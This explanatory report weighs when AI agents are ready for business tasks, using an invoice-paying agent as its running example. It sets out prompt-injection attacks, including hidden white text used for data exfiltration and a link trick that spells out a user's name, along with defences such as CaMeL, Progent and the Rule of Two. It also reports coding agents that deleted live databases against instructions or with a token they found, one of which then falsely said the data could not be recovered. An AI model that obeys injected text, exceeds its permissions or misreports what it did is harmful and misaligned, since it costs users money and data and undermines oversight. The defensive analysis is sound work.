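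Both companies also use a Gray Swan benchmark of indirect attacks on coding, computer use and other tools, but their results are hard to compare. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks and found that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Claude Opus 5 and a 20.0% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks and reported 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because GPT-5.6 Sol scored differently on the two sets, a buyer cannot directly compare Claude's 2.0% with Astra's 8.5%. OpenAI also tested Astra with safeguards switched on, while Anthropic tested Claude without safeguards.

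Google has disclosed less. In early 2026, VentureBeat reported that the card for Gemini 3 gave no absolute attack success rates. Anthropic's comparison includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Anthropic warns that this model's result is not directly comparable because it was one of the targets when Gray Swan collected the attacks.

These figures may already be slightly out of date, since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Independent tests of defences matter more than the exact ranking, because every vendor here chose what to test and publish.

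An agent can also make an unauthorised payment without an attacker. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of the relevant tests, or 4.3% with a policy on when to ask for approval. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol were 38.0% and 7.4%. OpenAI designed the tests to provoke mistakes, so everyday rates should be much lower, but a company that considers only hostile invoices will underestimate its risk.

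### The invoice agent as an expected loss

The vendors' position implies that the manufacturer can judge the invoice agent simply by comparing the estimated average loss with the savings. Suppose, for illustration, that the manufacturer has grown and now receives 2,000 invoices a month, one in 1,000 is hostile, 1% of hostile invoices succeed, and each success costs $50,000.

Expected monthly loss = 2,000 × 1/1,000 × 1% × $50,000 = $1,000

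If the agent saves five minutes of a clerk's time per invoice, and that time costs $30 an hour, it saves about $5,000 a month. The agent would then be worth using if its price and the cost of its ordinary errors total less than the remaining $4,000. The company should also subtract any fraud losses it would have had anyway, because clerks sometimes pay false invoices too.

The $1,000 monthly loss is an average. The company would lose nothing in most months and $50,000 about once every four years, with a 21% chance of at least one loss in any given year. A large manufacturer could absorb a $50,000 loss, but a small one with little cash might not, even though the average is the same for both.

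The result also depends heavily on the least certain numbers. The expected loss falls to $200 a month with the 0.2% success rate that Anthropic reports for a single attempt against Claude Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, and rises to $3,100 with the 3.1% it reports for GPT-5.6 Sol. But TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's rates come from test environments and do not give the probability of a breach in real use, and the same caution applies to Anthropic's.

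The number of hostile invoices is even harder to predict, because attackers respond to success. If criminals learned that the agent paid out and sent 100 hostile invoices a month instead of two, the expected loss would be $50,000 a month at the original 1%. The calculation is most useful when something limits the damage, such as a cap on each payment. Without a limit, an estimate based on last month's attacks could be far too low if attacks increase.

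The manufacturer could follow the vendors' method and widen the agent's role in stages. It might first let the agent match invoices to orders, then prepare payments for a clerk to approve, and make unsupervised payments only once it has months of records. At each stage, the manufacturer would replace some of the guesses in the calculation with its own data.

### Who pays for the lessons

The main objection to early release is that users bear the losses from which the vendor learns. Suppose 10,000 companies used the invoice agent under the same illustrative conditions. Each month, they would suffer about 200 successful attacks and lose $10 million in total. The vendor could learn from all 200, but a typical company would see one attack in four years and bear almost all of the loss itself, because vendors' standard terms give preview customers little compensation. Some of the people affected,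 such as a supplier who waits weeks for a missing payment, never agreed to take part.

Vendors can argue that users choose to join a preview, receive a warning and share in the improvements. OpenAI, for example, gave the new Atlas agent to every user, not only those who had suffered an attack. Holding agents back would also deprive people of the useful work the agents can do, and customers might turn to less careful competitors. OpenAI advises users to reduce their risk by staying logged out of sites the agent does not need, checking its confirmation requests and giving it narrow instructions.

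That reply works best for a customer who understands the warning and can act on it. VentureBeat reports Willison's objection that vendors should not expect ordinary users to spot prompt injections. An accounts clerk has little chance of noticing white text on a white background, and approval prompts help only if the person approving can see what is wrong.

The comparison with fraud also counts against the vendors. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, so banks and merchants bear most of the losses and have a strong reason to reduce them. AI vendors have other reasons to improve security, including their reputations, but they bear little of the direct cost. A vendor that accepted a meaningful share of the losses during a preview would have a much better answer to the objection, and would give customers useful evidence of how low it believed the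 risk to be.

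## The case for refusing production use without enforced limits

Many security engineers reject the vendors' expected-loss calculation because it depends on an attack success rate that attackers are always trying to raise. They argue that a company should keep an agent away from business-critical work until it has enforced limits. An enforced limit is a restriction that ordinary software applies outside the model, so it holds whatever the model outputs. These engineers consider an agent ready when the company could tolerate the worst thing an attacker could make it do.

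### Why the model cannot enforce its own instructions

Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a model that resists 99% of hidden instructions still fails by the standards of application security, because an attacker's job is to find the 1% that gets through. If the standard defences against SQL injection failed that often, attackers would break into systems within moments.

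David C of the National Cyber Security Centre calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because, unlike a database, it cannot reliably keep instructions and data apart. A confused deputy is a program that an outsider can trick into using powers the outsider lacks. Programmers can fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but David C believes they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks on a language model.

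Developers should therefore assume that anyone who can get text to the model can use every tool the model controls. If the manufacturer's payment tool accepts any account and any amount, a stranger could, in the worst case, use it by email to send any amount to any account. David C also recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing, a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A supplier may request a payment but not make one, so a model reading the supplier's invoice should not be able to make one either. David C writes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

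Vendors can now cite tests in which more than 99% of attacks failed. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, discusses a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026. It covered 72 scenarios, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and described an attack that auto mode might not stop. In this attack, the instructions for a software package tell the agent to fetch some files with a second package before running the tests, and the second package steals data. The request looks normal because the instructions for real packages contain similar ones. Invoices pose the same difficulty because they normally include a request to pay a particular account.

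### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. In September 2025, Abi Raghuram demonstrated such an attack on an agent in Notion, an app for notes and documents. Raghuram used white text on a white background in a PDF to instruct the agent to collect clients' names and revenue, add them to a web address, and search for that address. The search sent the data to the attacker's server.

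The ability to send data out is usually the easiest of the three to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which began to reach personal and small-business ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits outgoing network requests. OpenAI says injected text can still affect the accuracy of an answer. Willison approves of the design because no model decides which requests to allow, but he infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not offer robust protection against a determined data thief.

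Lockdown Mode would not protect the manufacturer from the hostile invoice, which diverts money through the company's own payment tool. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case by widening the third capability. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises developers to give an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs
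- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally

Making a payment changes state. Meta says an agent that needs all three properties should not operate autonomously and must have a person's approval or another reliable check.

The invoice agent has all three. It has to read what outsiders write and use the company's order and payment systems, so the manufacturer can only restrict the changes the agent makes. In Meta's example, a travel assistant searches the web and holds a customer's personal information, so a person must confirm each reservation or deposit. The manufacturer could likewise have a clerk approve every payment, or it could use software to restrict payments so that an invoice cannot redirect them.

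Meta cautions that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, and that a design can follow the rule and still fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

### Designs that contain untrusted text

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) set a stricter aim in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any harmful action. Developers combine several techniques to achieve this.

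The simplest limit is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. Willison (2026) found in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent* that Cowork, then a research preview, ran inside a virtual machine that appeared to contain only the folders the user had shared. Cowork could not open a file that was not there, even if it followed a hidden note. The invoice agent needs to read the accounts mailbox and add payments to a queue, but not to edit the list of suppliers.

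Another technique is to fix the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss. The assistant plans to read the calendar and then write to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a step or change the recipient, but it can change the email's contents.

Developers can also have a separate model read untrusted text. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed a privileged model that takes the user's instructions and controls the tools, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model never sees that text. It refers to the quarantined model's results by names such as "$email-summary-1", and ordinary software fills in the contents when needed.

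Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply a version of this to an agent that searches a set of files for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and may output only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can cause the model to label it an invoice, but it cannot make the agent send other files to an attacker.

But the quarantined model often has to return more than a yes or no. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. A hidden instruction in the notes could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The privileged model would then follow the correct plan but send the document to the attacker.

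### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, addresses that flaw by tracking where each piece of data came from. Willison gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder about a meeting.

1. The privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address, and sends the reminder.
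2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program, fetches the email and tags it as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model returns something in the format of an email address. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy that allows email only to trusted recipients. If the address is not one the user already trusts, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

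CaMeL's tags, called capabilities, record the source of each value and who may read it. An attacker who controls the email can still deceive the quarantined model into returning a false address, but that address still has its tag when it reaches the policy check.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves mathematically that, in designs of this kind, no change to data the software has labeled untrusted can influence a value that the software later tests and finds trusted. An attacker could rewrite the whole email without affecting anything the program treats as trusted.

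This protection makes agents less useful, by an amount that varies widely between tests. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports CaMeL's published results with OpenAI's o3 model on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office work. An agent using CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens. No attack of the kind CaMeL covers succeeded against the agent using it.

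*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower completion rate with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed only 49 of the 97 tasks, even without any attacks. The paper also tests an extension, CaMeLoT, which checks a whole plan before any of it runs. In 22 tasks, both systems allowed a plan that did not do what the user wanted. A better planning model might fix those plans. In another 17, including 6 of the 16 banking tasks, both systems blocked the plan for breaking a security rule.

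One of the rules that Nikolaou and colleagues give as an example suggests why payments are difficult:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

"AG" means that the rule holds at every point in every possible run of the plan, and "tainted" means that a value comes from an untrusted source. The agent may send money only if neither the recipient nor the amount is tainted. This would block payment of the hostile invoice, but it would also block payment of every genuine invoice if the agent took the recipient and the amount from the document.

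Similarly, *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences, partly with adaptive attacks, and found CaMeL the most effective overall. CaMeL also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

Agents that work by looking at a screen lose more performance under this design. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted it to such agents in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. These agents normally check the screen before each action, but here the planner had to write instructions in advance for whatever might appear on it. An average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches in AgentDojo. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld.

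Policies are also harder to apply when an agent works through a screen. A call to a payment tool includes the payee and the amount, but a click at certain coordinates might approve a payment or close a window. The manufacturer would therefore find it easier to limit an agent that uses a payment tool than one that clicks through the bank's website.

### How Progent checks tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), another system for securing agents, can work with an existing agent because it sits between the agent and its tools. Its policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool under stated conditions. Ordinary software compares every call with the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. A rule for the invoice agent might allow a payment only if the payee is on an approved list and the amount is below €10,000.

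People can write the rules, but Progent can also have a language model write them from the user's request and revise them as the agent learns more. An attacker might then deceive the model that writes the rules. To prevent this, a program called a solver compares the old policy, P, with the proposed one, P′. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that P allows, the new policy takes effect automatically only when

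A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

In other words, a revision may remove permissions freely, but adding one requires approval. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of revisions needed it.

Without a defence, attacks on a GPT-4o agent in AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time. The model's first set of rules cut this to 2.5%, and allowing revisions cut it to 1.0%, even though the researchers approved every new permission automatically. When a person reviewed the rules and new permissions instead, no attacks succeeded. Shi and colleagues found that the agent remained about as useful as before.

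The results depend on which model writes the rules. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security vendor, repeated part of the experiment using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, both as the agent and to write the rules. The share of tasks it completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task required about 15 times as many calls to the model. The manufacturer could avoid much of this by having its own staff write the rules, because an agent that does the same job every day does not need a new policy for each invoice.

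### What an enforced limit guarantees

An enforced limit guarantees that certain actions will not happen, even if an attacker completely deceives the model. With CaMeL, untrusted text cannot add a step to the plan or supply a value that the policy forbids. Progent blocks any tool call that its rules don't allow. These guarantees are stronger than a low attack success rate, but they hold only under certain assumptions.

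The policy has to be right. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantee depends on correct and complete rules, and that people easily make mistakes writing them. Anthropic has had this problem with simpler limits. Cowork's default settings allowed the agent to contact only a short list of domains, but in January 2026 the security firm PromptArmor noticed that the list included Anthropic's service for uploading files. An attacker could get the agent to upload a user's files to the attacker's account on that service.

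Claude's tool for fetching webpages had a similar gap, which Ayush Paul reported in July. Willison explains that the tool would not visit an address the model had made up, which should have stopped the model from putting private data into a link. But the tool would follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and persuaded Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. He also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links. In both cases the software correctly applied a rule that allowed too much.

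These systems also depend on data being labeled correctly. They generally trust whatever the user types, so if an employee pastes a supplier's message into a request, the system trusts it as if the employee had written it. Narisetty and colleagues point out that FIDES, another system that tracks the source of data, treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

The limits must also prevent harm through permitted actions. Shi and colleagues say that Progent cannot stop an attacker who persuades an agent to choose one valid product over another. Progent and CaMeL also cannot prevent an injected instruction from making a summary misleading, because writing a summary is part of the task. Foerster and colleagues built an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. Their agent's plan included closing such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and opened the attacker's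 site without departing from the plan.

CaMeL can also leak information indirectly. Its developers showed that an attacker could learn something about private data from whether the program stopped with an error.

### The invoice agent with enforced limits

The manufacturer can combine these techniques for its invoice agent. Its programmers would write the plan once, so no model would need to choose the steps.

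1. Software takes each new invoice from the mailbox and passes it to a reading model that has no tools.
2. The reading model returns only typed fields: a supplier number, an order number, an amount and a bank account number. Software rejects anything in the wrong format. There is no field for comments, which might carry instructions to another model.
3. Software looks up the supplier on an approved list that neither the agent nor the reading model can edit. Any payment goes to the account on that list, never to the account on the invoice.
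4. If the two account numbers differ, software holds the invoice. A clerk calls the supplier on a telephone number already on file.
5. Software compares the invoice with the order and subtracts earlier payments. It queues the payment if the amount is no more than 5% above what remains on the order, and otherwise sends the invoice to a clerk.

The illustrative 5% allowance leaves room for delivery charges and rounding. The table shows how the system would handle several attacks involving the €4,800 packaging order.

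| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| A hidden note gives a new bank account | No payment to the new account; a clerk calls the supplier |
| A hidden note asks for the supplier list by email | Nothing happens, because no step in the plan sends email |
| An unknown company sends an invoice | A clerk reviews it |
| The approved supplier adds €200 to the price | The system pays it |
| The approved supplier bills for goods it never sent | The system pays it, unless it also checks delivery records |
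| A fraudster has already persuaded a clerk to change the account on the list | The system pays the fraudster |

The hidden note may still cause the reading model to return the attacker's account number every time, but the software never uses that number for a payment. The manufacturer can therefore know that this particular attack fails without knowing the attack success rate.

The supplier number comes from the invoice, so a strict system would treat the account it identifies as tainted too. The manufacturer therefore has to make an exception for accounts on the approved list. With that exception, the software can guarantee that the money goes to an approved supplier, but not necessarily the right one. Matching the supplier to the order removes most of the risk of paying the wrong one.

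A false amount from an approved supplier is harder to stop, because paying approved suppliers is the agent's job, but the limits cap the loss. On an order for €4,800, the supplier can overcharge by at most €240, or €2,400 a month if it sends ten such invoices. In the vendors' illustrative calculation, each successful attack cost $50,000, and the company relied on attacks being rare. With the limits, the company can calculate the largest overcharge in advance and reduce it by lowering the allowance and sending more invoices to clerks.

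Ordinary errors also remain possible. If the reading model misreads €4,800 as €4,300, the payment passes every check and the supplier is underpaid by €500. Nikolaou and colleagues' approach could add rules about the order of steps, such as requiring a delivery record before every payment, but it would not make the model read more accurately.

### The loss of flexibility

Supporters of more capable agents object that limits like these turn an agent back into ordinary software. People want agents because they can handle requests that nobody planned for, and a fixed plan removes much of that ability. Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and still finds Amazon's cloud permissions confusing. He is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. If the rules are too strict,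 users will face constant approval requests and may start agreeing to everything.

The security engineers have a good answer for the invoice agent. The manufacturer needs flexibility in reading invoices, which arrive in hundreds of layouts and several languages, but it wants payments to work the same way every time. Suppose 850 of every 1,000 invoices pass all the checks and the other 150 go to a clerk. If a clerk takes five minutes per invoice, the agent still saves about 71 of the 83 hours that clerks would have spent on all 1,000.

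The answer is weaker when outside text is supposed to decide what the agent does. Ma and colleagues distinguish a request to pay the bill in a particular file, which names the action, from a request to do everything on an online to-do list, which leaves the action to whoever wrote the list. In the second case no fixed plan is possible, and the software cannot tell a legitimate task from a planted one by its source. The user can approve each action, but doing so takes up much of the time the agent was meant to save.

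Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this consequence. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models, so they recommend building agents for narrower tasks. The manufacturer could follow this advice by having one agent read everything in the accounts mailbox and draft replies for staff, with no power to send or pay anything, while the limited system handled payments.

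This division works because the manufacturer can define a safe payment precisely. A rule for the draft replies would be much harder to write. A hidden note could make the first agent falsely report to a clerk that a supplier's complaint had been settled, and no check on payees or amounts would catch it.

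## The case for deciding by measured reliability on the task

In July 2025, Replit's AI coding agent deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses, with no attacker involved. Replit lets people build software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a code freeze, meaning nobody was supposed to change the live system, and SaaStr counts eleven all-caps warnings that the agent did not follow. The agent then wrongly stated that the data could not be restored, but SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, recovered it.

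Replit had kept test data and live data in one database, and its main fix was to separate them. That enforced limit would have prevented the deletion. But it would not have made the agent any better at following instructions, and it gives customers no information about how often the agent ignores them.

In April 2026 another coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Abdelwahab gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was working on something unrelated when it found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete the data, which Railway later recovered. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Cyera, which sells security for AI agents, lists 188 cases in which agents caused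 damage without an attacker in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. These cases cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

Researchers who study agent reliability want companies to measure an agent's reliability on their own work before they depend on it. On this view, an agent is ready for a job when tests on that job show that the agent, together with the people who check it, gets enough cases right. The vendor's label doesn't matter, since a research preview could pass tests that a finished product fails. An average score on a public benchmark is not enough either, because it comes from other tasks and counts a deleted database the same as a badly formatted report.

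### Success on repeated runs

An agent can handle a request correctly on Monday and get the same request wrong on Tuesday, because a language model's output varies. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced a measure of this called pass^k. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged across tasks. If every attempt has a 90% chance of success, then

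pass^8 = 0.9^8 ≈ 0.43

so the agent gets through eight attempts without a failure only 43% of the time.

Software developers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same agent, pass@8 is 99.999999%. That figure is useful to a programmer who can test eight drafts and keep one that works, but not for the manufacturer's payments, which can't be repeated until one is correct.

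To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times, count the c runs that succeed, and work out what share of all possible groups of k runs contain only successes:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so that task contributes 0.6 to pass^2. It contributes 0 to pass^5 because one of the five runs failed.

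Two agents with the same average can differ greatly on this measure. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 43%, while one that always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest has a pass^8 of 90%. The second agent would suit the manufacturer better. If it always misread invoices from the same few suppliers, a clerk could take over those suppliers, whereas the first agent's errors could turn up on any invoice. The manufacturer also needs to know the average, because each invoice goes through only once and both agents would get about 100 of the first 1,000 wrong.

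Real agents fall between these extremes. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites τ-bench results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which succeeded in 61% of single attempts at retail tasks but had a pass^8 of only 25%. If every task had carried the same 61% chance, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o must have handled some tasks dependably and others hardly ever. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) shows this variation by sorting tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves.

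Newer models have the same problem on some kinds of work. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of its multi-stage analytical tasks. On the "divert" tasks, 11 of the 13 agents did not get all three attempts right on any task, and the best did so on 11.1% of them. On the "stop" tasks, GPT-6 Astra got each task right either on all three attempts or on none (its pass^3 equalled its pass@3).

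Buyers often cannot find such figures. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes the many studies that report only the average success rate, often from a single run. *BC-Bench* (2026), which covers programming work on business-management software, is an exception because it runs each task five times and reports the share of tasks in which all five runs succeed.

### Twelve measures of reliability

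Reliability involves more than repeated success. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, 2026) identifies four dimensions of reliability, based on how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries judge their systems. A reliable agent behaves the same way each time (consistency), copes with changed conditions (robustness), recognises when it is likely to be wrong (predictability), and does limited harm when it fails (safety). The paper divides these dimensions into twelve metrics, each scaled so that 1 is the best score.

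| Dimension | Metric | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Similarity between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Similarity between runs in the sequence of actions |
| Consistency | Resources | Variation between runs in cost, time and similar quantities |
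| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed data formats and tool interfaces, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy with reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a success has a higher stated confidence than a failure |
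| Predictability | Brier score | Average squared gap between confidence and outcome, which is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | Average severity of the worst violation, in tasks where the agent breaks a rule |

An agent gets a high outcome score for being consistent, even if it is consistently wrong. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, as does one that fails all five, while one that succeeds in four and fails in one scores 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues designed the score this way to measure reliability separately from accuracy.

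Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. Suppose the invoice agent states 80% confidence on every invoice and gets 80% of them right. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence doesn't help the manufacturer decide which invoices a clerk should check. That requires good discrimination, which means lower confidence on the invoices the agent gets wrong.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide catastrophic harm by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which builds on their metrics, rejects an overall score altogether. It advises setting a minimum result for each measure before testing, so that a company cannot lower the minimums after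 seeing how its agent did.

### What the Princeton tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors.

Each agent attempted every task five times, with the randomness setting at zero where the vendor allowed it. The researchers also reworded each task five ways, changed the format of the tools and data, and gave tools a 20% chance of failing. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. A language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

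Reliability improved much less than accuracy over the two years, rising moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA.

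The most capable recent models broke far fewer rules than older ones. Their most common remaining violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is the kind of error that would hurt the manufacturer.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores online. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The newest models on the tracker are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. On GAIA, neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. The tracker has no results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, so it cannot show whether they follow the same pattern.

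The same scores also suggest that accuracy is more informative than Rabanser and colleagues imply. Across the 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match, so a buyer who chose the most accurate agent would usually get one of the more reliable ones. The separate reliability metrics add more to what accuracy shows than the overall score does. For example, the least accurate agent scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, while an agent that gets 66.5% of tasks right scores 0.69.

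Measuring reliability is error-prone. In an early draft, the formula for outcome consistency gave a score of zero to every task on which an agent's results varied at all, even if the agent succeeded in four runs out of five. Outside readers spotted the mistake. The researchers also found that agents could sometimes access the answers to GAIA tasks, in a file in their working folder or on public websites. They corrected the formula and blocked the leaks they had found before publishing the final version, and their main conclusion still held.

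In *New Paper*, an essay on the early draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss how they might be wrong. Their choice of metrics is partly subjective. Reliability could also be improving quickly in absolute terms, and a straight line through their results would reach 100% in about three years. They doubt this linear trend will continue, because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before.

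Agents might also become so accurate that it no longer matters how their remaining failures are distributed. Rabanser and colleagues think that would take between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy for unsupervised, high-stakes work. At 1,000 invoices a month, 99.9% means one error a month and 99.999% means one roughly every eight years. They would accept much less from an agent whose work a person reviews, and an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant. A company therefore can't decide how reliable an agent needs to be until it decides how much of the work people will review.

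### How READY chooses what people check

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that Scale AI has proposed for making that decision, called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment). Scale sells data and evaluation services to AI developers and other businesses, so it gains if companies come to believe that agents need this kind of testing, but it has published the method in enough detail for others to check.

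READY tests an agent together with an oversight policy, a rule that determines which of the agent's actions or results a person must check. The test has four steps.

1. The company defines success for the workflow. For invoices, that might mean the right supplier, amount and order, and no skipped checks.
2. The company sets a target, such as 95% of cases right after any human review.
3. Testers run the agent on a sample of real cases and use one part of the sample to find the cheapest oversight policy that meets the target.
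4. They freeze that policy and test it on the remaining cases. The agent qualifies only if those cases give strong statistical evidence that it meets the target.

In the simplest kind of policy, the agent finishes a case and states its confidence. The company accepts the result if the confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise sends it to a person. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

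R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. The average cost of a case is

K = m + r × (1 − c)

where m is the cost of running the agent and r is the cost of a review. If Y is the target, testers look for the threshold that gives the lowest K while keeping R at or above Y. When m and r are fixed, this is simply the threshold that sends the fewest cases to people.

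The formulas show why accuracy alone is not enough to judge whether an agent is fit for the work. Raising the threshold lowers c, which costs money. It should also raise a, but only if the agent tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

### The clinical-audit study

Chatrath and colleagues tried READY on 16 agent systems, using 750 questions about hospital records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. To answer it, a system had to find the relevant blood tests and apply the medical definition. It could answer yes or no, or report that the record lacked the data or was medically ambiguous. The researchers used 375 of the questions to choose each policy and the other 375 to test it.

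On the first half, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%, a difference of one case. But to meet a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to its errors. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4, compared with 50% by chance.

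The statistical test for Sonnet 5 works as follows. It answered 264 of the 375 test cases without review and got about 84% of them right. The true rate could be lower, because the sample might have been lucky. A standard calculation called the Clopper–Pearson method finds the lowest true rate at which a result this good would still occur 5% of the time, and here that is about 79.5%. Chatrath and colleagues had no human reviewers, so they assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right. Combining the two gives

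0.704 × 79.5% + 0.296 × 90% ≈ 82.6%

which is above 76%, so Sonnet 5 qualified. GLM-5.2 did not. It needed review in only 10.9% of cases and its estimated reliability was 76.2%, but its lower bound was 72.5%.

The researchers chose policies that reached 81% on the first half of the cases, five points above the target, to allow for luck. Across a range of targets, 95% of policies chosen with this margin qualified, compared with 46% of those chosen without it. A company that tunes a threshold on its old invoices without running the second test could easily choose one that met the target only by luck.

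The gap between the two systems depends heavily on the assumption about reviewers. Chatrath and colleagues repeated the analysis with other values for this assumption, and both systems qualified at every value shown here.

| Reviewed cases assumed to end up right | Review needed, Claude Sonnet 5 | Review needed, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% |

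The difference between the two systems is almost zero with perfect reviewers but very large with weaker ones. This comparison doesn't establish how well people catch an agent's mistakes in practice, but a company that guesses could choose the wrong agent.

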